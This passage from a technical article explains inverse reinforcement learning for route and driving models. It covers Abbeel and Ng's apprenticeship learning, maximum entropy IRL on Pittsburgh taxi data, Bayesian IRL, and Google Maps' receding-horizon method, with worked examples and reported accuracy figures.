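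When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert for any weights. Which policy does so may depend on the weights, and the true weights are still unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. With k features, the person never has to examine more than k + 1 policies. The alternative is to compute the mixture of policies whose average totals come closest to the expert's. The mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each drive and follows it to the end.

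The projection version needs no optimisation software. It tracks a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of its current mixture, and uses the difference w = μ_E − μ̄ as the next reward. After step 4 has produced the best policy for that reward, the algorithm moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

For example, suppose an empty road has two lanes, and the expert's totals are 6 for the right lane and 4 for the middle lane. The learner starts with a policy that always drives in the middle, with totals (0, 10). The first reward is then (6, −6), and the best policy for it always drives on the right, with totals (10, 0). The line between these two points passes through (6, 4), so one round is enough. The final mixture drives on the right with probability 0.6 and in the middle with probability 0.4, and it earns as much as the expert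 under any weights.

Yet this mixture never changes lanes, while the expert may do so on every drive. The reward of 6 for the right lane and −6 for the middle also reflects what the starting policy lacked rather than what the expert wants, since an expert who likes both lanes equally could have produced the same totals.

### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem states that both versions stop after at most

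n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof shows that every round shrinks the remaining distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor, √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). Take 15 features, as in the driving experiment below, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. No two policies can then differ by more than 10 in total reward, so ε = 1 allows a shortfall of a tenth of that range. The factor is 0.9997, and the explicit form of the bound in the proof comes to about 11,000 rounds.

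The second theorem covers the error that comes from estimating the expert's totals from a limited number of recordings. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

independent trajectories. With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, this is 30/0.01 · log(600) = 3,000 · 6.4, or about 19,000 trajectories. As lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's method point out, the number grows with the features and does not depend on the number of states or on how complicated the expert's policy is.

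For the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng recorded one two-minute trajectory per driving style, or 1,200 steps at ten steps per second. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 22 steps away are discounted to less than a tenth of their value, so one could try to treat the drive as 54 separate pieces of 22 steps. Even if these pieces were independent, the formula would guarantee only an error below 19. The error can never exceed 10, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for this experiment.

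In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Umar Syed and Robert Schapire of Princeton later proved a bound without the factor k for a related algorithm, and they believe it also holds for the projection version. But their bound has larger constants, and the same inputs still give about 11,500 trajectories.

### A grid world where the true reward is known

Both bounds were far too pessimistic on Abbeel and Ng's grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each of its 64 blocks had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction, as on Ng and Russell's grid. The expert followed the optimal policy, and the features recorded which block the agent was in. In 40 runs of up to 30 rounds, with the expert's totals known exactly, the two versions approached the expert at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster.

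They then varied the number of recorded trajectories and compared the method with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeats the expert's action in any state the expert visited in the recordings and acts randomly elsewhere. The second picks the expert's most frequent action in each block, and the third picks each action in a block as often as the expert did. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. A version given the locations of the blocks with rewards needed even fewer. The theorem would have required about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of the possible range.

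The comparison gave apprenticeship learning two advantages. It could plan with the exact dynamics of the grid, whereas the copying methods used only the recordings. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy in its collection, which can only be identified using the true reward. The two methods that choose one rule per block could not match the expert with any number of recordings, because the best action differs within a block. The result still supports learning a reward, because the reward, the more succinct description, took less data to learn.

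### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and cannot brake. It can steer into one of three lanes or onto the verge on either side, and sometimes it can avoid a crash only by driving onto the verge. Five features record the car's position across the road, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with zero meaning a collision.

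One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. Two other drivers stay on the right. One leaves the road to avoid cars, and the other drives on the verge and swerves back to hit them. The last driver stays in the middle lane and ignores everyone else. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, solving a discretised version of the driving problem in each, and a person then inspected the policies and picked one.

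These are some of the totals from Abbeel and Ng's results, scaled so that they can be read as shares of driving time, together with the weight on collisions in the reward behind the chosen policy:

| Style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learned | Right lane, driver | Right lane, learned | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
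| Right lane, nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The policies clearly reproduce the styles, although some matches are loose. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32%. Abbeel and Ng never wrote down a true reward for these styles, so they could not measure the policies' performance and had to judge it by eye. The person who picked the policy also supplied some of the knowledge that the reward was meant to capture.

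Matching copies bad driving as closely as good driving. Syed and Schapire showed this in a similar simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert had 2.23 collisions per second, and so did the policy from the projection algorithm. The policy from their own algorithm had none. Their algorithm assumes that the engineer knows which features are good and which are bad, so it can use weights that are never negative and look for a policy that beats the expert in the worst case. This assumption is sensible for collisions, but an engineer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad has to include it with both signs. If every feature appears with both signs, the algorithm goes back to copying the expert.

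### Are the weights a usable reward?

Abbeel and Ng note that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, but they do not claim to have recovered the true reward, and their theorems guarantee nothing about any particular set of weights. For the nice driver, the right lane has a weight of 0.0318, the middle lane 0.0078, the left lane 0.0077, and the two verges −0.0035 and −0.0439. This is the order the driver intended, although the middle lane's weight is only 0.0001 higher than the left lane's.

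The sizes of the weights are harder to defend. Driving in the right lane instead of the middle adds 0.024 to the reward per step, and being in a collision subtracts 0.077 per step. At ten steps per second, about a third of a second in the right lane offsets a tenth of a second in contact with another car. The published figures omit the weights on the other distances, and those weights might discourage the car from coming so close. The simulated car could nearly always avoid a crash, so the small collision penalty did little harm. If avoiding a collision required a long detour or wait, a planner with these weights might accept the collision.

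Later projects did reuse learned weights in new places. The slides on Abbeel and Ng's method describe a car that learned from demonstrations in one parking lot and then planned paths through another. In 2008, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng applied a variant to a four-legged robot. They labelled about 20 good footholds on a simple board, learned a reward with 25 features and used it to plan paths across terrain not used in training.

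### What thirty rounds cost

Each driving style required solving 30 control problems, so all five required 150. The total computation is therefore the number of rounds multiplied by the computation needed to solve one problem, plus the computation needed to evaluate each new policy.

Value iteration, the solver in the grid experiment, starts with a guess at the value of every state and updates all the guesses with the Bellman equation in repeated sweeps. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) states that one sweep takes on the order of M·N² operations for N states and M actions. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so cutting it to a hundredth takes 44 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99, the value in the grid experiment. A move on the grid can end in only about four places, so one sweep takes roughly 260,000 multiplications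 instead of a billion. One solution then takes 120 million multiplications, and 30 solutions take 3.6 billion, which a modern laptop can do in seconds.

In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) measured running times for Syed and Schapire's algorithm, which has the same inner loop. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, reaching 95% of the expert's value took 6 seconds on a 16-by-16 grid, 406 seconds on a 128-by-128 grid and 1,874 seconds on a 256-by-256 grid. The largest grid has 256 times as many states as the smallest and took 291 times as long. On a 24-by-24 grid, increasing the number of features from 64 to 576 raised the time from 14 to 130 seconds, because the program evaluated each new policy on every feature separately.

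Growth in proportion to the number of states sounds harmless, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. As Ng explains in *MachineLearning-Lecture17*, from a Stanford course, cutting each of n variables into k values produces kⁿ states. A car needs about six variables for its position, direction and the corresponding velocities, and a helicopter needs twelve. The following times assume ten values per variable and the same time per state as on the largest grid:

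| Variables | States | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 1 million | 8 hours |
| 8 | 100 million | 33 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 900 years |

Faster computers can handle only a few more variables, and ten values per variable are often too coarse. With 100 values per variable, the helicopter would have 10²⁴ states. By Ng's rule of thumb, dividing up the state space works well for two or three variables and becomes extremely difficult beyond six. Reinforcement learning with neural networks avoids listing the states but needs many interactions. If training one policy takes a million interactions, 30 rounds take 30 million.

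Fewer rounds would mean fewer control problems to solve. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, instead of k log k. With 15 features, both explicit bounds come to about 11,000 rounds, but with 1,000 features, theirs is 28,000 and Abbeel and Ng's is 1.15 million. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed that the projection version is essentially the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method from 1956, which removes a logarithm from the bound. They also added steps that reduce the weight of poor policies chosen in earlier rounds. With these steps, halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of rounds to the bound, whereas it at least quadruples the older bounds.

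In their analysis, the inner loop solves one control problem per round because this takes far less computation than finding the feature expectations of every policy and picking the closest mixture directly. Even a 5 by 5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, policies that always take the same action in the same state.

The solutions to these control problems need not be perfect. Syed and Schapire proved for their algorithm that an error in the inner loop adds a proportional amount to the final error, so an engineer can accept less accuracy to save time. But Ho and colleagues warn that poor planning can make the results much worse. Their method improves the policy by one small step for each new guess at the reward, instead of solving the whole control problem, and it could handle tasks with more than 600 continuous inputs.

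Syed and colleagues replaced all the rounds with a single linear program, as Abbeel and Ng had suggested. Its unknowns are the discounted counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and its constraints make the visits to each state match the arrivals there. On the 128-by-128 grid, it took 80 seconds instead of 406. It still requires known dynamics and a complete list of states, and it learned worse policies when the experts were far from optimal. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) returns to matching expected features, but it also learns the features and updates the policy directly. All three of these faster methods produce a policy but no reward function.

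## Taxi routes in Pittsburgh: a probability model of imperfect experts

Real drivers are less consistent than Abbeel and Ng's, who kept to one style because the experiment required it. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a popular route planner. They also showed 21 students seven routes between two familiar places, and no route was the favourite of more than eight. Some of these choices are mistakes, and others have reasons that maps don't record, such as a dislike of a stressful junction.

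In a companion paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced the assumption of a perfect expert with a probability model in which better routes are more likely. They fitted the model to the GPS records of Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

### Why imperfect experts cause trouble

Suppose a trip has two possible routes, one of 10 minutes and one of 12, and drivers take the shorter one 7 times in 10. Ng and Russell's inequalities can hold on every trip only if both routes are equally good. If travel time is the only feature, its weight must then be zero, which makes the reward zero everywhere.

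Abbeel and Ng's method can match the drivers' average of 10.6 minutes by mixing a policy that always takes the shorter route with one that always takes the longer. But the longer route is best only under a reward that favors longer trips, so the two policies are optimal for contradictory rewards. With more features, many different mixtures match the drivers' averages. If a driver covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles over them on that trip.

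Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, had already made some allowance for imperfection. Their method looks for small weights w and small errors ζ that satisfy, for each demonstration,

w · f(demonstration) + ζ ≥ max over all paths [ w · f(path) + L(path) ]

Here f adds up the features along a path, and L measures how far the path strays from the expert's, for example by counting the places that only the planner visits. A demonstration therefore has to score higher than every alternative, and by a wider margin when the alternative is very different. The error ζ makes up any shortfall, but the objective penalizes it. Each update runs a planner once per demonstration, on a map that adds a bonus for straying from the expert's path. It then moves the weights towards the features of the demonstration and away from those of the planner's path. The method works with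 any fast planner, so it can handle large maps. After training on a single path drawn on a satellite image, it could plan routes in another part of the map that followed roads or stayed hidden among trees, depending on the path it was shown.

The method has trouble when no reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives, which according to Ziebart and colleagues happens often with imperfect experts. In the two-route example, let L be 1 for taking the other route, let the penalty on ζ grow in proportion to ζ, and penalize large weights only slightly. The method then sets the penalty for each minute at 0.5 whether drivers take the shorter route 6 times in 10 or 9 times in 10. It predicts the more popular route correctly, but not how often drivers will take the other one. In fairness, Ratliff and colleagues only set out to mimic the expert's choices and made no claim about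 a true reward.

### From maximum entropy to a formula

Maximum entropy IRL assigns a probability P to every path from the start to the destination. The average features under these probabilities must equal f̃, the average features of the demonstrations. Many distributions satisfy this matching condition, which comes from apprenticeship learning. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, a quantity that grows as probability spreads more evenly. This distribution therefore favours some routes over others only as far as the matching condition requires. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this maximum entropy principle in 1957.

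Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximising under constraints, turn the requirements into extra terms. The multipliers θ enforce the match, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one:

−Σ P log P + θ · (Σ P f − f̃) + λ(Σ P − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each path's probability is zero, so −log P − 1 + θ · f + λ = 0. Solving for P gives

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ · f(path)) over all paths

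The term θ · f is a weighted sum of features, so the multipliers θ act as reward weights. This gives P(path) = exp(reward)/Z, where the partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7.

If each minute costs 1, the 10-minute route has probability e⁻¹⁰/(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or about 0.88, and the 12-minute route has 0.12. The drivers took the shorter route only 7 times in 10, so a cost of 1 is too high. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Their average log probability is θ · f̃ − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is Σ P f, so the gradient is

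f̃ − Σ P(path) · f(path)

or the demonstrated features minus the features that the model expects. With a cost of 1 per minute the model expects trips of 10.24 minutes, while the drivers average 10.6. The gradient therefore lowers the cost, and it reaches zero at log(7/3)/2, or about 0.42, where the model's average is also 10.6 minutes. The log probability has no false peaks, so small steps uphill cannot get stuck on the way.

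Abbeel and Ng's result guarantees that once the features match, the model's expected reward equals the drivers' under any reward that is a weighted sum of these features. The guarantee holds for someone who picks routes at random with the model's probabilities. It doesn't extend to always taking the best route under the learned weights, although doing so saves 36 seconds per trip in this example.

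The best route is the same whether the cost is 1 or 0.42, so the size of the weight here reflects only how consistently drivers choose it.

### Summing over every route

There are far too many routes to list. Fifty junctions with two choices each already allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives a procedure that needs only repeated sweeps over the road network:

1. Backward pass: give the destination a Z of 1 and every other place 0. Then repeatedly set the Z of each other place to the sum, over the roads leaving it, of exp(−cost of the road) times the Z of the place where the road ends. The result is the total weight of all routes from that place to the destination.
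2. Forward pass: do the same from the start, which gives Z′, the total weight of all routes from the start to each place.
3. The expected use of a road is Z′ at its beginning, times exp(−cost), times Z at its end, divided by Z at the start. Multiplying by the road's features and adding up all roads gives the expected features.

In a small example network, a direct road from A to B costs 10. Another road, which costs 1, leads from A to a junction C, and two roads costing 9 each lead from C to B. All three routes therefore cost 10, and each has a probability of one third. The backward pass gives Z(C) = 2e⁻⁹ and Z(A) = e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹ · 2e⁻⁹ = 3e⁻¹⁰. The expected use of the road from A to C is e⁻¹ · 2e⁻⁹ / 3e⁻¹⁰, or two thirds.

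The backward pass is value iteration with a sum in place of the maximum, so the algorithm still has an inner loop. It must run new passes for every change to the weights and every new destination.

### Choosing routes or choosing turns

A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had dealt with imperfect experts by giving probabilities to single actions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a))

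where Q*(s, a) is the best total available after taking action a in state s, and α expresses how reliable the expert is. With α = 1 in the small network, both roads out of A have a best total of −10, so each gets one half. The drivers who reach C split again. The direct route therefore has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each, although all three cost the same. On the way back, all three roads branch at B, and each route gets a third.

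Ziebart and colleagues use a figure with this layout to show that the action-based model penalises routes through areas with many branches, so the best route may not be the most probable. The path model counts whole routes instead. If two routes differ only in which side of a square they use, it counts them separately and doubles the probability of going that way. Whether this is right depends on whether drivers think of them as different routes.

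One advantage of Bayesian IRL over the path model is that it keeps the whole range of rewards that fit the demonstrations. The probability of a reward R given the demonstrations is proportional to exp(α · Σ Q*(s, a)) times the prior probability of R. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average of these rewards minimises the expected loss. To estimate the average, their algorithm moves through the space of rewards in small steps, accepts or rejects each step according to its probability, and plans again only when a step changes the best policy. It beat Ng and Russell's method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states.

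However, for a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, their bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the number of states, which is 90 billion for a network of 300,000 road segments. Gleave and Toyer (2022) write in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian IRL is difficult to scale and has worked only in relatively simple environments. Searching for the single most probable reward avoids the sampling, but the search can get stuck on false peaks in the action-based model, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

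### Twenty-five drivers and 100,000 miles

GPS devices recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues matched the records to a map with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. The 22 features are the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The model uses the same weights for all trips, even though their destinations differ.

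Even the two passes take a lot of computation at this scale. For routes of up to 200 segments, the two passes together process 360 million transitions for one trip and about 670 billion for one round through the training trips. Ziebart and colleagues therefore fitted the model within a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all routes up to a certain length, which made the fitting much faster without introducing false peaks.

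The restriction also limits cycles. A driver could circle a block any number of times, and each number of laps counts as a separate route. If four loops start at a junction and each has a reward of −1, one lap adds a total weight of 4e⁻¹ = 1.47, two laps add 1.47², and the sum grows without limit. If each loop has a reward of −2, one lap adds 0.54 and the sum converges to about 2.2, counting 1 for no laps. The drawback of the restriction is that routes outside the class have zero probability, so the learned weights depend on which routes the class includes.

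The test gave each model the start and destination of a trip and compared its predicted route with the real one:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
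| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did significantly better than every other model on every measure. The share of trips it predicted almost completely was nearly ten percentage points higher than for the fastest route, but only about two points higher than for the lowest-cost route with the action-based weights, so most of the benefit came from learning the weights at all. Its advantage over the action-based model is clearer in the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, it gave real routes on average about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. The comparison tests only the action formula, without Ramachandran and Amir's averaging over rewards.

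*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added features for time of day, traffic reports and each individual road segment, and trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and the share of trips predicted almost completely rose to 61.0%. The larger training set may account for some of the improvement. Given the destination, the model predicted 93.2% of turns correctly, compared with 86.2% for the best model that looked up what drivers had done at the same junction before.

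The learned reward weights can be converted into penalties in seconds, including a fixed 1.4 seconds per road segment that discourages routes made of many short streets. An ordinary shortest-path program can use these penalties to plan a route between any two points on the map. When a road becomes congested, only that road's penalty has to rise. The weights for individual segments can't help in another city, but those for road types and turns might, although neither paper tests this.

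Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original paper's passes, which begin with a Z of 1 in every state. These passes only approximate the expected features, as Ziebart confirmed to them. They wrote an exact version and tested both on taxi trips in Porto, using a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact version predicted routes best, and the original did far worse than assuming drivers take the shortest route. The Pittsburgh fit may have avoided the problem because it used a restricted class of routes. Training one model on the Porto data took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation.

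### When actions have uncertain outcomes

On a road map, a turn always leads to the same place. For settings with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 multiplied the weight of each path by the probability of its chance events. They offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer show how the model can go wrong when outcomes are random. In their example, a safe route always earns 1, while a shortcut earns 1 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −49.5. Without discounting, the safe route has a weight of e, the successful shortcut 0.5e and the failed shortcut 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The model therefore predicts that a third of drivers will take the shortcut and nearly all of them will succeed, even though drivers can't control the outcome. If real drivers avoid the shortcut, a learner using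 this model has to attribute their choice to something other than the risk of failure.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each action given what the expert knows at that moment, and leaves out the randomness of the world. Maximising it under the same matching condition gives, without discounting,

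Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These equations resemble the Bellman equation with a soft maximum, which stays close to the largest Q when one action is clearly best. The model now averages over chance outcomes before it applies the exponential, so the shortcut has a Q of −49.5 against 1 for the safe route, and the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about 10⁻²². The gradient is still the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. When every action has only one possible outcome, the model reduces to exp(reward)/Z, so the correction does not affect the taxi results.

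Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect flights of 100 steps by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, because no cost function has an optimal flight that matches the noisy ones. The maximum causal entropy controller did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. With quadratic costs like the helicopter's, it is guaranteed to do at least as well.

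### Where the sum becomes impossible

Both passes store a number for every state, so, like value iteration, they fail when the system has many variables. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles and speeds, Z becomes an integral over every possible motion. With seven motor commands at each of 100 steps, this integral has 700 dimensions. The helicopter was an exception because linear dynamics and quadratic costs allow an exact formula.

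*Diversity in Action* (2020) calls finding Z the "most daunting task" in such problems and lists several approximations. One treats the demonstrated trajectories as the only possible ones. Another replaces the reward near each demonstration with a quadratic curve, for which the integral has a formula. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead generates a limited number of feasible trajectories and sums over those. All three approaches leave out most of the options the expert could have chosen, even though the rejected options provide much of the evidence about the reward.

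The backward pass also cannot run when the dynamics are unknown, because it needs to know where each action leads. A learner with a simulator can instead find the model's policy by trial and error, but Gleave and Toyer note that computing Z is equivalent to solving a complete reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for randomness. The learner would have to solve that problem again after every change to the reward, so later methods estimate Z from sampled trajectories.

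## Google Maps: route rewards for a worldwide road network

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned a reward function for the entire Google Maps network, which has 200 million road segments, compared with about 300,000 in Ziebart and colleagues' map of Pittsburgh. They kept the inner loop, which solves a planning problem for every recorded trip, but made each problem much smaller and quicker to solve. As in Pittsburgh, the states are road segments and the actions are turns. Every turn has a negative or zero reward, so the best route is the one whose total reward is closest to zero.

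### A new problem for every destination

The model treats a trip's destination as a state where the driver stays forever and receives zero reward. Moving the destination changes the value of almost every other segment, since a good road for a driver going to the airport may be a detour for a driver going elsewhere. Each destination therefore defines its own planning problem, although the roads and their rewards stay the same.

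Google has a strong practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A reward needs at most one number per turn, or about 360 million for the whole network. A table of policies needs a probability for every turn and every destination, or 7 × 10¹⁶ numbers. A neural network could store the policy more compactly, but Google would have to run it at every step of every requested route. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that with a reward, the company computes the numbers for all roads once, saves them in a database and answers each request with a fast graph search.

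Training is harder. The maximum entropy model's backward pass starts at the destination and reaches one segment further with each sweep. An average recorded drive covers about 100 segments, so its starting point has no value until about the hundredth sweep. On the full network, 100 sweeps over 360 million turns take 36 billion steps for one trip, and the study trained on 110 million trips. Memory is an even tighter limit, because the worldwide road features don't fit into a processor's fast memory for even a single update.

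### Smaller maps

Barnes and colleagues divide the world into regions, each with its own reward function. They assign every trip to one region, train all the regions in parallel and then join the rewards into a worldwide map. Each region must be large enough for the planner to consider all reasonable routes between the two ends of a trip, and they put the minimum at a metropolitan area.

Separate rewards for each region also allow for local habits. When Barnes and colleagues applied rewards learned in one of five cities to another, accuracy usually fell. Swapping rewards between Barcelona and Syracuse, New York, lowered it by 9.1% in one direction and only 0.2% in the other. The drawback is that no region learns from another's data, but accuracy did not depend on a region's size, so even the smaller regions seem to have had enough data.

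Within a region, the program stores the road graph as a table with one row per segment and one column per possible exit. The segment with the most exits sets the number of columns, and most rows are partly empty. Two changes shrink the table:

- Splitting breaks up segments with many exits. One with five exits can become two linked entries, the first with two exits and a free link to the second, which has the other three. No route is lost, and the table now needs three columns instead of five.
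- Merging joins a segment that has only one exit to the segment after it, since the driver has no choice to make there. The program adds up their features. This is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features and approximate if a neural network computes it.

In the test areas, the two changes together cut the average number of rows from 124,402 to 84,944 and the average number of columns from 4.9 to 3.0, making the table 58% smaller. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the quality of the routes. A format that stores no empty cells was 50 times slower in a test on the Indonesian city of Bekasi, because graphics processors work best on regular tables.

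### Better starting values

The original backward pass gives every segment except the destination a starting Z (the total weight of its routes to the destination) of 0. Barnes and colleagues start with the weight of the single best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds quickly for every segment at once. The best route is one of the routes in the sum, so

0 ≤ exp(reward of the best route) ≤ Z

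and the new starting value is never further from the answer than the old one. In the small network from the Pittsburgh section, the correct value at A is 3e⁻¹⁰, the old start is 0 and the new one is e⁻¹⁰. Both starts need two sweeps there, but on a real map the new start gives distant segments a sensible value before the first sweep. They call this version MaxEnt++. It trained 16% faster than the original with no loss of accuracy.

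The Google researchers also tried replacing the sweeps with standard numerical software. One package became unstable because the weights shrink exponentially with distance from the destination. Another solved the forward pass directly, which was faster up to about 10,000 segments but didn't help beyond that.

### Receding horizon inverse planning

The largest change was to do the expensive calculation only for the next few turns. Receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP) assumes that a driver chooses among all possible routes, with probabilities, for the next H turns and then takes the single best route to the destination. The algorithm processes each recorded trip as follows:

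1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the best total reward, V₀(s), from every segment s to the destination.
2. Run H sweeps of the soft Bellman equation, Vₕ(s) = log Σ exp(R(s, a) + Vₕ₋₁(s′)), where the sum covers the exits a and s′ is the segment that each one leads to.
3. Give each exit a probability in proportion to exp(R(s, a) + V_{H−1}(s′)).
4. At every segment of the trip, compare two continuations. One takes the driver's actual turn and then follows the model, and the other follows the model from the start.
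5. Raise the reward of roads that appear more often in the first continuation and lower it for those that appear more often in the second.

In the small network, with H = 1, the model compares only the best route through each exit from A, so the direct road and the road to junction C each get a probability of one half. With H = 2, it also counts both routes onward from C, so the probability of taking the road to C rises to two thirds.

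Both predictions are familiar from the Pittsburgh section, because RHIP is the action-based model of Bayesian IRL when H = 1 and MaxEnt++ when H is unlimited. When H = 0, RHIP has no random choices and becomes maximum margin planning, provided that the reward includes the bonus for straying from the driver's route. Changing H therefore switches RHIP among three methods that rest on quite different arguments.

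In the experiments, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the original maximum entropy method. One would expect greater accuracy to take more time, since a larger H means more sweeps and more random routes to follow. Barnes and colleagues suspect that people also weigh many options nearby and only estimate the rest of the trip. That is plausible, but the differences in accuracy are too small to show much about how drivers think.

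A finite H also keeps RHIP's sums over routes finite, because RHIP follows the best route after H turns. In the maximum entropy model, these sums can include endless detours and become infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw this in training as sudden jumps in the error when rewards came close to zero.

### How much the routes improved

The data are two weeks of trips that people made while using navigation, with their identities removed. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million from different dates for validation. An average drive lasted 13 minutes and covered 9.7 kilometres.

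The researchers compared three forms of reward: a weighted sum of features with 3,900 parameters worldwide, a small neural network with 144,000, and a separate number for each turn on the map, with 360 million. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Every version started from Google's existing formula, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the travel time, so the learned rewards refine one that people had already written.

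Most of the comparisons covered nine metropolitan areas, because training on the whole world takes so much computation. The table gives the share of drives that exactly matched the best route under the learned reward. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of drives, and the best route under the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7%.

| Method | Weighted sum | Neural network | Per-road numbers | Network plus per-road numbers |
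|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Action-based | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP (best H) | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The form of the reward matters much more than the choice among the three probability models. Per-road numbers add about four percentage points to the weighted sum, whereas RHIP beats the next best method by 0.23 points. The paper calls this lead statistically significant, but its p-values are 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers such as scooters, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper notes that the test is conservative because all the methods predicted the same trips, but RHIP's speed is still the best argument for it.

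The worldwide model used RHIP with the largest reward function. Training took 1.4 GPU-years (one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for 1.4 years), spread over a large cluster, or about 0.4 GPU-seconds per training trip. The model matched 49.6% of drives exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned formula and 38.9% for the fastest route. This is a relative gain of 15.9% over the hand-tuned formula, ranging from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

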